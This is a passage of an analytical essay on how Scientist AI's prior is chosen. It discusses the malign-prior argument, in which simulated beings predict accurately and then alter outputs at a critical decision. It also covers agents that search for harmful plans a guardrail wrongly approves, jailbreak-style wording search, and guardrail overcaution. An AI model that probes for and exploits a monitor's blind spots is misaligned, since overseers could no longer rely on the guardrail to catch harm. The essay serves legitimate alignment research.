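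*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument from an invented programming language that is like Python except that programmers must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to use one command, with each letter repeated ten times, that runs the rest as ordinary Python. If the invented language had security features that Python lacked, the shortest programs would bypass them.

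Programs that predict our records might be similarly indirect. One program could simulate our universe and pick out the records. Another could simulate a different, simpler universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that people in other universes make decisions using a simplicity prior, and that this prior gives weight to their simple universe. They could then simulate us, output correct predictions for as long as necessary, and change the output when an important decision depended on it. This would take an enormous amount of computation, but Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalize long running times.

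Xu guesses that such a universe could take about 16 bytes to specify: six for the rules of Conway's Game of Life, eight for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and two for where to read the output. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to their neighbours. Eight bytes seems optimistic for the starting pattern, since no one has found one that leads to intelligent life. But Xu allows anything up to 1,000 bytes, and compares this with the roughly one million bytes needed to single out an important decision that someone makes with this prior.

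An obvious objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns malign needs extra code for the change. The 2025 argument that a hidden agenda adds bits to a theory makes the same assumption. Xu replies that the program needs to contain only the laws and starting point of a universe, because the beings who evolve there come up with the strategy themselves. If that is right, penalizing length works against agendas that someone has to write into the program, but much less well against those that arise from simple rules.

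The 2026 design also requires every mechanism that governs a future event to have governed some past event, so a causal model can't switch to new laws after training. This blocks crude versions of the trick. It may not block Xu's version, because the beings' universe follows the same laws before and after they interfere.

The beings might also decide that simulating other universes isn't worthwhile, since it would take resources they could use for themselves, and beings with opposite aims might cancel one another out. Xu thinks civilisations with vast computing power could be willing to give up those resources, and that the simplest universe might outweigh its rivals.

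Cole Wyeth was sceptical of the argument for years, but Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, finds no obvious logical flaw in it. The paper reduces the argument to a comparison of the lengths of two hypotheses. An ordinary hypothesis has to describe our universe and then locate the observer, and the prior doesn't rule out any location, even the inside of a star. The rival hypothesis has to describe the beings' universe, but it can locate the observer in fewer bits, because the beings simulate only places where someone makes decisions. If the rival were ten bits shorter overall, it would start out about a thousand times as probable.

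Wyeth doubts that the rival hypothesis is shorter. The beings' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have plenty of computing power, and the beings would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses probability whenever an important moment passes without interference. If it predicted a 10% chance of interference each time, 50 such moments would reduce its odds by a factor of about 200. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

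That guess seems reasonable, because so many conditions have to hold at once. But the point about quiet moments is less reassuring for Scientist AI, because its dataset is fixed before anyone uses it for an important decision. The limits on a predictor's total error don't help much either, since beings who wait for the right moment need only one error.

Changing the formula for the prior may not remove the problem. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* maintains that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the problem. A reviewer of Xu's essay says the danger arises with any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses directly predict its own observations. Scientist AI would prefer simple explanations, but its hypotheses describe a world in which its own answers are ordinary variables, and its records are labelled with sources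 and dates. This might make the observer simpler to specify in an ordinary hypothesis and so reduce the beings' advantage, though no one seems to have worked out by how much.

### The reply in the 2026 paper

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being such an agent itself, because updating on data gives it no aims. If such a model came to dominate the posterior, they expect people to notice it in the system's explanations. They also expect it to make the system more cautious, since a posterior that gives the model high probability will predict the harm the agent does, and the guardrail will withhold the answer. A malicious process hidden in the network's weights would make Q depart from P_n, which training penalises.

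The point about caution works well for agents inside our world. If a poisoner might be running the ten websites, a hypothesis that includes the poisoner raises the estimate of harm. Xu's beings are a harder case, because they control what happens next in their simulation and can arrange for no harm to follow there. Suppose the hypothesis that includes them has 60% of the posterior and gives a 0.1% chance of harm from an answer, while the ordinary hypothesis has 40% and gives 2%. The weighted average is 0.86%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would release an answer that it would have blocked on the ordinary hypothesis alone.

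Their point about explanations is stronger. The system has to state its latent assumptions in words, so an auditor would probably notice an assumption that we live in a simulation whose owners want this answer released. This depends on the assumption appearing in words rather than staying hidden in a long piece of code that happens to predict well.

### Priors chosen for safety

People who worry about such hypotheses could choose a prior that gives less weight to them. A speed prior would penalize the beings' universe because its long history is slow to simulate, although a faithful simulation of our own universe is slow too. Xu also reports an argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that even fast programs could be malign. Alternatively, Xu suggests, precise details of history could determine the reference language. Simulating those details would take a lot of computation, so the beings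 would struggle to predict which version of the prior to target.

Michael Cohen, later a co-author of both Scientist AI papers, built a safety argument around the choice of prior. In 2019 he proposed a theoretical agent that talks to a human operator in a sealed room and collects rewards only until the door opens. Such an agent has no reason to seek power outside the room if it believes nothing there affects its reward. But its experience might equally fit a model in which its reward is the number in the computer's memory at some later time, after people outside have had a chance to change it. An agent that believed this model would have a reason to influence the outside world.

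Cohen therefore needed a prior that gave less weight to models of this kind, and tried several. An early version used the length of the program that simulates the environment. After Christiano objected that this would behave strangely in any finite time, Cohen switched to counting the internal states of the machine that runs the program. The version published in 2020 penalises models for the amount of memory they need, on the assumption that modelling the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room.

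The aim stayed the same while the prior changed, so safety was clearly a reason for the choice. If models of the outside world had needed less memory, Cohen would have had to look for yet another prior. Even so, the penalty pushes the agent towards a belief that its designers have good reason to think is true, since they built the room and know when the reward arrives.

A more radical proposal is to look for a "benign" prior whose hypotheses aren't programs at all, so that they couldn't contain simulated beings. One sketch describes only what a particular person believes, on the assumption that the person is undecided about a statement by default, holds roughly consistent opinions, and changes them by a limited number of bits per second. The mathematics is unfinished, and the approach would suit Scientist AI badly because its posterior would be about what someone thinks of the solvent rather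 than whether the solvent is toxic.

### Does a safety motive spoil a prior?

A prior chosen for safety can still be a good guide to the truth. We can check by comparing its probabilities with what the designers believe. Cohen's penalty brings the two closer, so in that case the safety motive doesn't make the prior less accurate.

Suppose next that a designer, after taking all the data into account, thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that Xu's beings exist and are interfering. The 2026 paper requires every causal model to have a probability above zero, so the designer can't delete the hypothesis but could lower its probability almost to zero. That would change any answer by at most one in a million. The prior would depart slightly from the designer's beliefs for a practical reason, and no user would notice the loss of accuracy.

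Tilting the prior between T and S is different. A designer who considers them equally likely, but enters odds of 8 to 1 for T as a precaution, raises the estimated chance of harm from 2.1% to 3.6%. The prior can then no longer be called purely epistemic, because the system would present the higher figure as an honest probability to everyone who asked, even though nobody believes it, including the designer.

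Consequence-invariance can't distinguish these cases, because each posterior is consequence-invariant relative to its own prior. It also doesn't help designers who have no settled belief for the prior to match, as is usual when they choose between reference languages or between penalties for length, time and memory. If they decide on grounds of safety, they contradict nobody's beliefs, but their choice is value-laden in the sense used here. Bengio and colleagues couldn't allow that choice if "epistemically neutral" is read strictly.

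## Can a system avoid depending on a single prior?

Designers who can't justify one reference language over another might try not to rely on either. They could compare the answers under several priors, act on the most worrying plausible hypothesis, use the data to weight the languages, learn a prior from experience, or let a public body choose. Each approach still requires a choice, but some make that choice matter less.

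### Reporting several answers

The simplest approach is sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing an answer under other priors to see whether it changes. For the solvent, the system would report a 90% probability of toxicity in language A and 20% in language B. For the boiling point of a common solvent, the two figures would nearly match, and a user could rely on either.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) treats the prior as a critical assumption. It recommends that drug companies repeat the analysis with a range of "alternative reasonable choices" for the prior.

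Training a separate network for each prior would take a lot of compute, but a system can instead adjust the posterior it already has. It multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Moving from language A to language B divides the odds of T (ten websites report the facts) against S (one site guesses and nine copy it) by 64, from 8 to 1 to 1 to 8.

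The shortcut works only for hypotheses the system has already found. Suppose a hypothesis has a posterior probability of one in a million under language A. A sample of a thousand hypotheses from that posterior would almost certainly miss it, yet a language that shortened the hypothesis by 20 bits relative to its rivals would raise its probability to about 50%. The analysis would make the answer look stable when it isn't.

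Sensitivity analysis shows where priors disagree but doesn't reduce the disagreement, and someone still has to decide which alternatives are reasonable. The solvent looks reliably toxic if the designers test only languages in which T is shorter, but hardly any answer looks reliable if they include languages built around fairies.

### Sets of priors

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues left open whether the Bayesian approach is agnostic enough about theories, and cited Augustin and Cuzzolin, who study alternatives to a single probability distribution. One alternative, robust Bayesian analysis, starts from a set of priors, often called a credal set. It updates every prior in the set with Bayes' rule. The lowest and highest resulting probabilities of a hypothesis are called its lower and upper probabilities.

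The two readers of the laboratory report started at 10% and 50%. If more laboratories independently report the same success, each report multiplies both readers' odds by four.

| Favourable reports | Lower probability that the compound works | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 31% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 98% |

Anyone whose prior falls between the two readers' priors stays between them as the evidence comes in, and the gap closes. A set of priors works well in this case because nobody has to decide which prior was right.

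T and S predict the same records, so more records can't narrow the interval for them. The interval's width depends only on how much the prior varies across the languages in the set.

| Largest head start for either hypothesis | Probability of T | Probability that the solvent is toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 33% to 67% | 40% to 70% |
| 3 bits | 11% to 89% | 20% to 90% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% to 99.9% | 10% to 99.9% |

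More data can even widen an interval, as the shopkeeper's 1,000 transactions did for the probability that he was honest.

A system that uses a set containing everybody's prior may never learn anything. Three favourable reports multiply the odds by 64, but someone who started at 1 in 6,400 ends at only 1%, and someone who started lower ends lower. If the set contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, its lower probability stays at 0 and its upper probability at 1 after any finite number of such reports. To get useful answers, the designers have to exclude some priors, and so decide whose opinions are too extreme to count.

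A guardrail also needs a rule for acting on an interval of probabilities. It could block an action whenever the upper probability of harm exceeds the limit. This is cautious, but with a wide set of priors it would block almost everything, since some prior in the set will usually favour a hypothesis on which harm is likely. People with different priors can all accept the interval, but only because it commits them to less than a single probability would. The 2026 version of Scientist AI goes back to a single prior, P_0.

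### Acting on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) kept a single prior but changed how a guardrail uses the posterior. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the other members' lower estimates may outweigh the correct one. If it always acts on the highest estimate, it never underestimates the danger. Since some theories are much less plausible than others, they propose taking the highest estimate among the plausible ones.

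To decide which hypotheses are plausible, rank them from most to least probable in the posterior. Keep a hypothesis if it has at least a fraction k of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. The theorem is that if

k < δ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the hypotheses kept. This holds at every step, however long the system runs.

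The proof tracks 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. When the true hypothesis generates the data, this number can't rise on average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and expect a profit. So, with probability at least 95%, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below a twentieth of its prior. If k is smaller than that, the true hypothesis stays on the list with at least the same probability.

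The guarantee therefore depends on the prior. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe, 95% confidence requires k to be below about 4 × 10^(-32). In a language where it takes 110 bits, k must be about a thousand times smaller. Nobody knows how long the true hypothesis is, so the designers have to guess.

The method can still remove some disagreements. In the earlier guardrail example, the averaged estimate of harm was above a 1% limit in one language and below it in the other. The less probable hypothesis has a posterior of 11% in either language. With k at 10%, both hypotheses stay on the list and the highest estimate of harm is T's 4%, so both guardrails block the answer. The method also applies caution to the guardrail's decision and not to the probabilities, so a hospital that asks how toxic the solvent is still gets a probability that nobody has adjusted for caution.

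The language matters again for hypotheses near the cut-off. Suppose a third hypothesis, that a poisoner runs the websites, also fits the records and takes 18 bits in language A and 20 in language B. With k at 1%, it stays on the list in A, where its posterior is 1.4%, but not in B, where it is 0.3%. If it predicts a high chance of harm from an answer that is safe under both T and S, the guardrail blocks the answer in A but allows it in B.

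Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. Given enough data, the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated harm estimates at least as much harm as the true hypothesis does. But the result requires every hypothesis to predict a different distribution of data, so it doesn't cover pairs like T and S.

They tested both methods in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and its rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, which imitated a conflict between profit and safety. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with k near 1 rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With k near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom caused an explosion but earned little. At intermediate values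 of k, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the hypotheses.

The agent gave each of the 1,024 possible strings the same prior probability, so a 95% guarantee would need a k below 0.00005, at the very cautious end of the range. With larger values of k, the danger estimates were too high more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe actions. They were usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion. The experimenters also drew the hidden string from the agent's prior, so the game doesn't show how well the guardrail would work with a bad prior.

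Bengio and colleagues discuss a pair of hypotheses much like T and S, in which a variable means either that harm has occurred or that someone has recorded harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so the odds between them stay at the prior odds. With a small enough k, both remain on the list, and a system that considers tampering with the records harmful could avoid ever doing it. But simple hypotheses that wrongly predict harm may also survive any amount of data. Limiting the resulting overcaution is an open problem, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

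### A prior over languages

Another idea is to give each language a weight and average the priors:

P_0(H) = the sum, over all languages, of (weight of the language) × 2^(-length of H in that language).

With 1,024 equally weighted languages, a hypothesis's penalty is at most ten bits more than its length in the language that describes it most briefly. A hypothesis that is short in any of the languages therefore gets a reasonable prior probability.

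The data can also change how much each language counts. Suppose a full description of the world contains the laws of chemistry as well as either T or S, and the laws the data support take 20 fewer bits in language A than in B. Descriptions in A then gain a factor of about a million over those in B, so T ends up with nearly the 8-to-1 advantage over S that it has in A. Someone who began with 99% of the weight on B would reach almost the same odds. This reduces disagreement, provided people consider the same languages and accept that a language suited to chemistry is also a good guide to how websites behave.

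But the designers could add a language A′ that matches A on everything the data can settle and gives the shorter description to S instead of T. The data can't favour A over A′, so the odds between T and S depend on the starting weights of A and A′. The designers could give simpler languages more weight, but they would need a language in which to measure simplicity. They could put a prior over the possible weights, but that prior would need a justification too. Wherever they stop, the formula adds everything up into a single prior over hypotheses, and the system still depends on it.

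Medical statisticians face a small version of this regress. A mixture prior combines results from an earlier trial with a component that assumes little, which reduces the earlier trial's influence if the new data conflict with it. The FDA notes that the main difficulty is choosing how much weight to give each component. More flexible methods let the statistician choose a function that determines how quickly the old data lose influence as the conflict grows, but the FDA warns that this flexibility may make any particular function harder to justify.

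### Priors learned from data or from people

A prior based on earlier evidence seems less arbitrary than one based on a language. In the trial that supported the 2022 approval of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, the main analysis used a Bayesian model that included results from an earlier trial of the same product.

But evidence about one group may be a poor guide to another. Suppose a drug helped 300 of 500 adults and 20 of 50 children. If each adult counts as much as a child, the estimated success rate for children is 58%. If ten adults count as one child, it is 50%. Ignoring the adults gives 40%. The FDA warns that adult results at full weight would often overwhelm the children's results. Someone has to judge how much adults resemble children in the relevant respects, and they can't do so from the adults' data alone.

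Scientist AI's dataset is already supposed to contain the relevant evidence, so if its designers also learned a prior from those records, they would count the evidence twice. Counting one laboratory report twice would move the reader who starts at 10% to 64% instead of 31%. The designers could set aside some records for learning the prior, but learning from those records by Bayes' rule would require an earlier prior.

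Using a language model's probabilities as the prior would bring in the outlook of the people who wrote its training text. If they more often describe websites as reporting facts than as copying one another, T would get a higher prior probability, whether or not that is warranted. This would partly undo the separation between "someone wrote X" and "X is true".

In their short-term plan of 2025, Bengio and colleagues propose building a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model to generate hypotheses. Their 2026 design rules out starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model, except in experiments. Starting from such a model is less of a concern than using it as the prior, P_0. Enough training should remove the influence of the starting point, but the prior's influence would remain because it defines what the Predictor is trained to match.

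Designers could also ask specialists for their probabilities through a structured procedure, called expert elicitation. The FDA considers this helpful in some cases for deciding how much to rely on earlier data, and wants companies to set the procedure in advance. People who trust the same experts can agree on a prior obtained this way, but it won't persuade those who think the experts were all taught the same mistakes. Someone also has to choose which experts to ask.

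### Choosing a prior in public

Drug regulation offers an example of a public procedure for choosing priors. In January, a Federal Register notice (2026) announced the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which the agency had committed to publishing under a law on drug companies' fees. The guidance makes nonbinding recommendations. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, takes the guidance's main message to be that companies must justify their Bayesian designs, not just that the FDA allows them.

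Under the guidance, a company should specify its whole prior before the trial and defend every assumption behind it. If the prior draws on outside evidence, the company should review everything relevant, including results that suggest the drug doesn't work, and explain why it left any source out. It can sometimes help to decide, before seeing the results of earlier trials, how much to borrow from them. The company should also report how much information the prior contains, as an equivalent number of patients, and show how the conclusions change under other priors.

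The FDA finds no single method for constructing an uninformative, or neutral, prior that everyone prefers. It also cautions that such a prior can have a large effect when the data contain little information about a quantity.

The guidance mostly keeps values apart from the prior, as Scientist AI does. A trial might count as a success if the probability that the drug's benefit exceeds a threshold *a* is greater than *c*. When the company and the FDA choose *a* and *c*, they can consider how serious the disease is and how bad it would be to approve a useless drug. When they interpret the posterior directly as a probability that the drug works, the prior is supposed to summarise the existing evidence accurately.

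Some trials that might stop early are an exception. To keep the false positive rate at a chosen level, a company may use a sceptical prior, which gives little probability to large benefits, instead of a stricter decision rule. The prior is then value-laden in the sense used here, because it is chosen to control the error rate, as a threshold would be. This is fairly harmless when everyone judges the trial by its error rate, but the same practice would mislead a Predictor's users.

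LawZero could adopt much of this procedure. Before training, it could publish its reference language and its rules for counting bits. It could also name several alternatives and report which of the guardrail's verdicts change under them. It could report how many bits of a hypothesis's lead come from the prior and how many from the data, instead of an equivalent number of patients. Fixing the language before anyone sees the verdicts would stop a company from trying ten languages and keeping the most profitable one. Bengio and colleagues already require explicit, audited criteria for choices made outside the Predictor, such as which answers to release, and the same rule could apply to P_0.

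But a prior for a clinical trial usually concerns a few quantities, and earlier studies often provide evidence about them. P_0 covers every question at once, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug if it finds the prior unconvincing, and no agency has comparable authority over reference languages. An agency with that authority could settle which language a company must use, and people who preferred another might accept the decision because the process was fair, but the decision would give them no new reason to think that the solvent is toxic.

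## Is choosing a prior as hard as specifying human values?

One motive for building Scientist AI is that nobody knows how to write down human values. If choosing a prior were just as hard, the design would only replace one unsolved problem with another. We can compare the two tasks by asking whether anyone can write down a specification, whether informed people agree on it, whether evidence corrects mistakes in it, how serious a small mistake is, and whether a system that optimises hard will exploit the mistake.

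### Writing it down and agreeing on it

Once the designers have fixed a language and a way to count bits, a description-length prior gives each hypothesis a probability of 2^(-L), where L is its length in bits. This one-line rule covers theories that nobody has thought of yet, including the true one if some program can express it. The designers don't need to know any physics to write the rule. Fixing the language takes many decisions, and so far researchers have done so only for toy machines. But the options for each decision are fairly clear, and a patient team could work through them.

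Nobody has a comparable rule for values. A designer can write a precise utility function, which is a formula that scores every outcome, but it is hard to know whether the formula leaves something out. A hospital might score its wards on survival, pain and waiting times, and realise only later that it had forgotten to include whether patients could see their families. A computer can list all programs, and so all the theories that programs can express, but no known procedure lists everything people care about.

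Disagreements about priors are also often easier to resolve than disagreements about values. Two scientists with different reference languages will both prefer Newton's laws to a long table of planetary positions, and where they do differ, a new measurement can often settle the dispute. Two people who disagree about assisted dying may agree on every fact about it, so no measurement would help. Still, some values are easier to agree on than some priors. Nearly everyone wants a guardrail to block nerve gas recipes, including people whose priors would lead them to disagree about whether one website copied another.

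### Leaving something out

The harm from an omission depends on how a system uses the specification. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so the robot can't keep raising some attributes without lowering others.

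Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. Suppose no attribute can go below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

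| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Objective at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser raises true utility, as the designers wanted. But the objective keeps rising after true utility peaks, so the optimiser continues until true utility is lower than when it started.

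The damage is limited here because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where they can fall much further. The theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed objective that omits it will push utility below any given level. This holds whichever attributes the designers omit and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

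Suppose, for example, that the robot can trade one attribute for another, unit for unit. The first unit gained adds 0.5 in value, and each further unit adds half as much as the one before. The first unit lost reduces value by 1, and each further unit lost reduces it by twice as much as the one before. After ten trades, the gains total just under 1 and the losses total 1,023.

The robot's mistake does more harm the longer the robot optimises. A poor prior behaves almost the opposite way when predicting data, because the total extra log penalty has a fixed limit, however many forecasts the system makes.

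This comparison is a little unfair, because it sets an objective with a hole in it against a prior without one. A prior that gave the true hypothesis a probability of zero would have no limit on its losses either. And if the recommender's objective mentions all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement too much weight, it does less damage:

| Weight on revenue and engagement, relative to the other two | True utility when the objective is at its maximum |
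|---|---|
| Equal | 20.0 |
| Twice as much | 19.0 |
| Ten times as much | 15.5 |
| The other two omitted | 14.1 |

Completeness therefore helps a lot, and designers can achieve it easily for a prior but not for values. But even with nothing omitted, a tenfold error in the weights leaves the system worse off than its starting point of 16. By contrast, making the true hypothesis ten times less probable adds at most 3.3 bits to the total log penalty.

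### Does the world correct the mistake?

Choosing a prior may also be easier than specifying human values because the world corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that if a system forms its beliefs badly, "reality hits back at your broken predictive mechanism via predictive losses", and training then fixes the problem. In his view, a bad utility function isn't corrected this way, because many different utility functions are equally coherent.

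An engineer who thinks a bridge can carry 50 tonnes, when it can carry only 30, is likely to discover the mistake. But an engineer who wants to save steel whatever the consequences could correctly predict the collapse and build the bridge anyway, so the collapse wouldn't show that they were wrong about anything.

This and the limit on predictive losses are good reasons to think that a prior is much easier to specify than values. Designers can write a rule that covers every hypothesis, start with an imperfect version, and rely on data to improve it, whereas with values they would have to notice every mistake themselves.

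People can correct a robot's goals, even if physical evidence doesn't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a person who gives the robot a new objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. This reliably increases utility for a while if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react. If the robot might waste resources, the person can guarantee against a loss only by switching it off immediately. The person must also know which attributes currently matter most, and the robot mustn't interfere with the updates. Correcting a false belief about a boiling point is much easier, because a few honest measurements are enough.

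Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective leaves out. If the objective is suitable, every gain in it is then a real gain, but they expect such a ban to be hard to implement when the omitted attributes are many and unknown.

The opposing view is that Scientist AI has only moved the specification problem, because the prior determines how strongly evidence corrects a belief. Prediction errors correct a system's predictions, but many sets of beliefs lead to the same predictions. The person who thinks all emeralds are grue makes no prediction error that would prompt them to reconsider, and neither does the economist who has written off studies of a policy.

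A forum essay, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, makes a similar objection without mentioning priors. It argues that no amount of data reveals the right causal model unless the system takes actions or starts with causal assumptions. For example, people who take vitamins might be healthier because vitamins work, or because wealthier people can afford both vitamins and good doctors. Records of who bought vitamins and who fell ill could fit both explanations equally well. In Scientist AI, any assumptions favouring one explanation would have to come from P_0, its prior over causal models.

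A commenter replied that such assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. Bengio and colleagues build in the first assumption by excluding causal models in which a cause comes after its effect. This rules out the idea that today's vitamins improved last year's health, but not the idea that wealth explains both vitamin use and good health, because wealth can come before both. The essayist answered that a system relying on what people say about causes would be indexing human knowledge, not doing science.

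That seems too harsh, because the system can learn from experiments that other people ran. If researchers decide by coin toss who gets vitamins, wealth no longer affects who takes them, so the system can use the results to separate the effect of vitamins from the effect of wealth. The essay is right about causal questions where nobody has run an experiment and no other evidence separates the explanations. The essayist also doubts that anyone can construct a formal language that maps onto reality, which researchers have attempted for decades. The 2026 design avoids this problem by also allowing hypotheses in ordinary language.

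Evidence corrects a prior only partly, and the prior determines the conclusions where evidence doesn't settle the question. But choosing a prior doesn't simply recreate the problem of specifying human values, because evidence can make the choice matter less. Any language that a sensible team would choose for the prior leads to nearly the same estimates of boiling points after a modest number of measurements. Evidence doesn't correct a robot's values in this way, since a robot that ignores well-being can learn every fact about it and still ignore it.

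### When someone searches for the errors

The prior's errors matter more if someone is looking for them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Users jailbreak today's chatbots in the same way, by searching for wording that gets past the safety training.

Suppose an uneven prior causes a guardrail to approve one harmful plan in 1,000. Someone who proposes a single harmful plan has a 0.1% chance of getting it approved. If the errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and an agent that tries 10,000 is almost certain to succeed.

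In the interview, Bengio answers partly that the system will estimate how reliable its answers are, and can reject a question when its answer isn't reliable. This should catch many cases where the network, Q, fails to match the posterior, P_n, but not errors that come from the prior. If the prior is wrong, a network that matched P_n perfectly would give the wrong probability of harm with a very narrow margin of error.

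An agent that searches for approved plans therefore exploits the prior's errors by finding whatever the harm estimate neglects, much as the recommender did with diversity and well-being. This pressure comes from the agent rather than the Predictor, which is trained only to match P_n. If nobody uses the Predictor to screen plans and the people asking it questions aren't trying to fool it, the prior's errors stay closer to accidents, because nothing is searching for them.

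Some people will try to fool the AI. In interview highlights published by the host, Wiblin, Bengio explains that the mathematical guarantee covers harm the AI does of its own accord, but does not prevent bad people from using it to do harm. Those people have the most reason to search for questions on which the prior makes danger look unlikely.

Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that identifying the right harmful event, H, in a way that withstands optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think the design can do without such an H, but an agent trying to get its plans approved puts that same pressure on H. If H is "someone dies", the agent may find a plan that leaves everyone alive and destitute. After the 2025 talk, an audience member suggested that an agent screened by the Predictor would have to know something about human values. Bengio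 replied that the Predictor was only part of the solution and that the agents would need careful design too.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, warn more generally that a mathematical guarantee may rely on a formal definition of safety that is too narrow to rule out a catastrophe. Their main concern is whether different safety techniques fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures always coincide, that will happen 10% of the time. A company that used ten Predictors trained with the same P_0 to check one another would be close to the second case for any error that came from P_0.

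### The answer depends on the question

A third position is that the answer depends on how the prior is used, because choosing a good prior and specifying human values are both harder for some questions than for others.

| Question | What would correct a poor prior | What the designers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does this solvent boil? | A few measurements | Almost any prior that allows the right answer |
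| Is it toxic, given ten matching websites? | A good toxicity test | Sensible odds until someone runs the test |
| Did a chatbot manipulate this user? | Possibly no record of what the user did | A view of what it is to want something |

A prior that is wrong about people's motives can still give the right boiling point, and users can rely on the Predictor for chemistry while ignoring what it reports about motives. So although the designers have to choose one P_0 for all these questions, the hardest question doesn't have to set the difficulty of the whole task. Errors from an incomplete objective are harder to isolate. The recommender that ignored well-being also handled revenue and engagement wrongly, because it gave them resources that would have done more good elsewhere.

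This third position seems the most accurate. It also implies that choosing a prior is about as hard as specifying values when the question is what people value.

### Working out what someone wants

Designers who can't write values down can't rely on a system to infer them from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's actions depend on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions, and an observer sees neither. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the wants as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the process of turning wants into actions as a planner, which includes all the person's biases. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is what the person does in every situation.

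Take someone who buys a lottery ticket every week. At least four pairs of planner and reward function fit:

| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Fairly sensibly, but overestimating small chances | More money |
| With the same bias, but always working against their own wants | Less money |
| Perfectly | To do exactly what they do |
| In a fixed way that ignores their wants | Nothing |

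All four pairs predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching for longer can't help. They prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Guessing the wrong reward function could lead to a large loss. Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

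A preference for short descriptions favours the silly explanations. Every pair that fits the person's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. The last two rows contain little else, because a short piece of code can turn a policy into "wants to do exactly this", so they are close to the shortest descriptions possible.

A realistic account also has to specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that details like these make the realistic account longer than the silly ones. If the realistic account were 1,000 bits longer than a silly one, it would start out 2^1000 times less probable, and no behavioural data would change those odds because both accounts fit the behaviour perfectly.

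Simplicity also can't distinguish wanting more money from wanting less. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few bits, so the pairs in the first two rows have nearly the same length. If a system gave them equal probability and then tried to act for the person, the two reward functions would cancel out and the system would have no reason to prefer any outcome.

In the ten-websites example, which account was shorter could depend on which sensible language was used. Here, sensible languages mostly give the same result, but that result is useless. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest, but designing it on purpose would require already knowing the realistic account.

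Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the best possible predictor is one that "fits the data and has a small description length". The hypothesis that people want to do exactly what they do meets both conditions. In the same interview, he listed what people actually want among the topics on which we lack ground truth, so the system would have to infer it largely from what people say.

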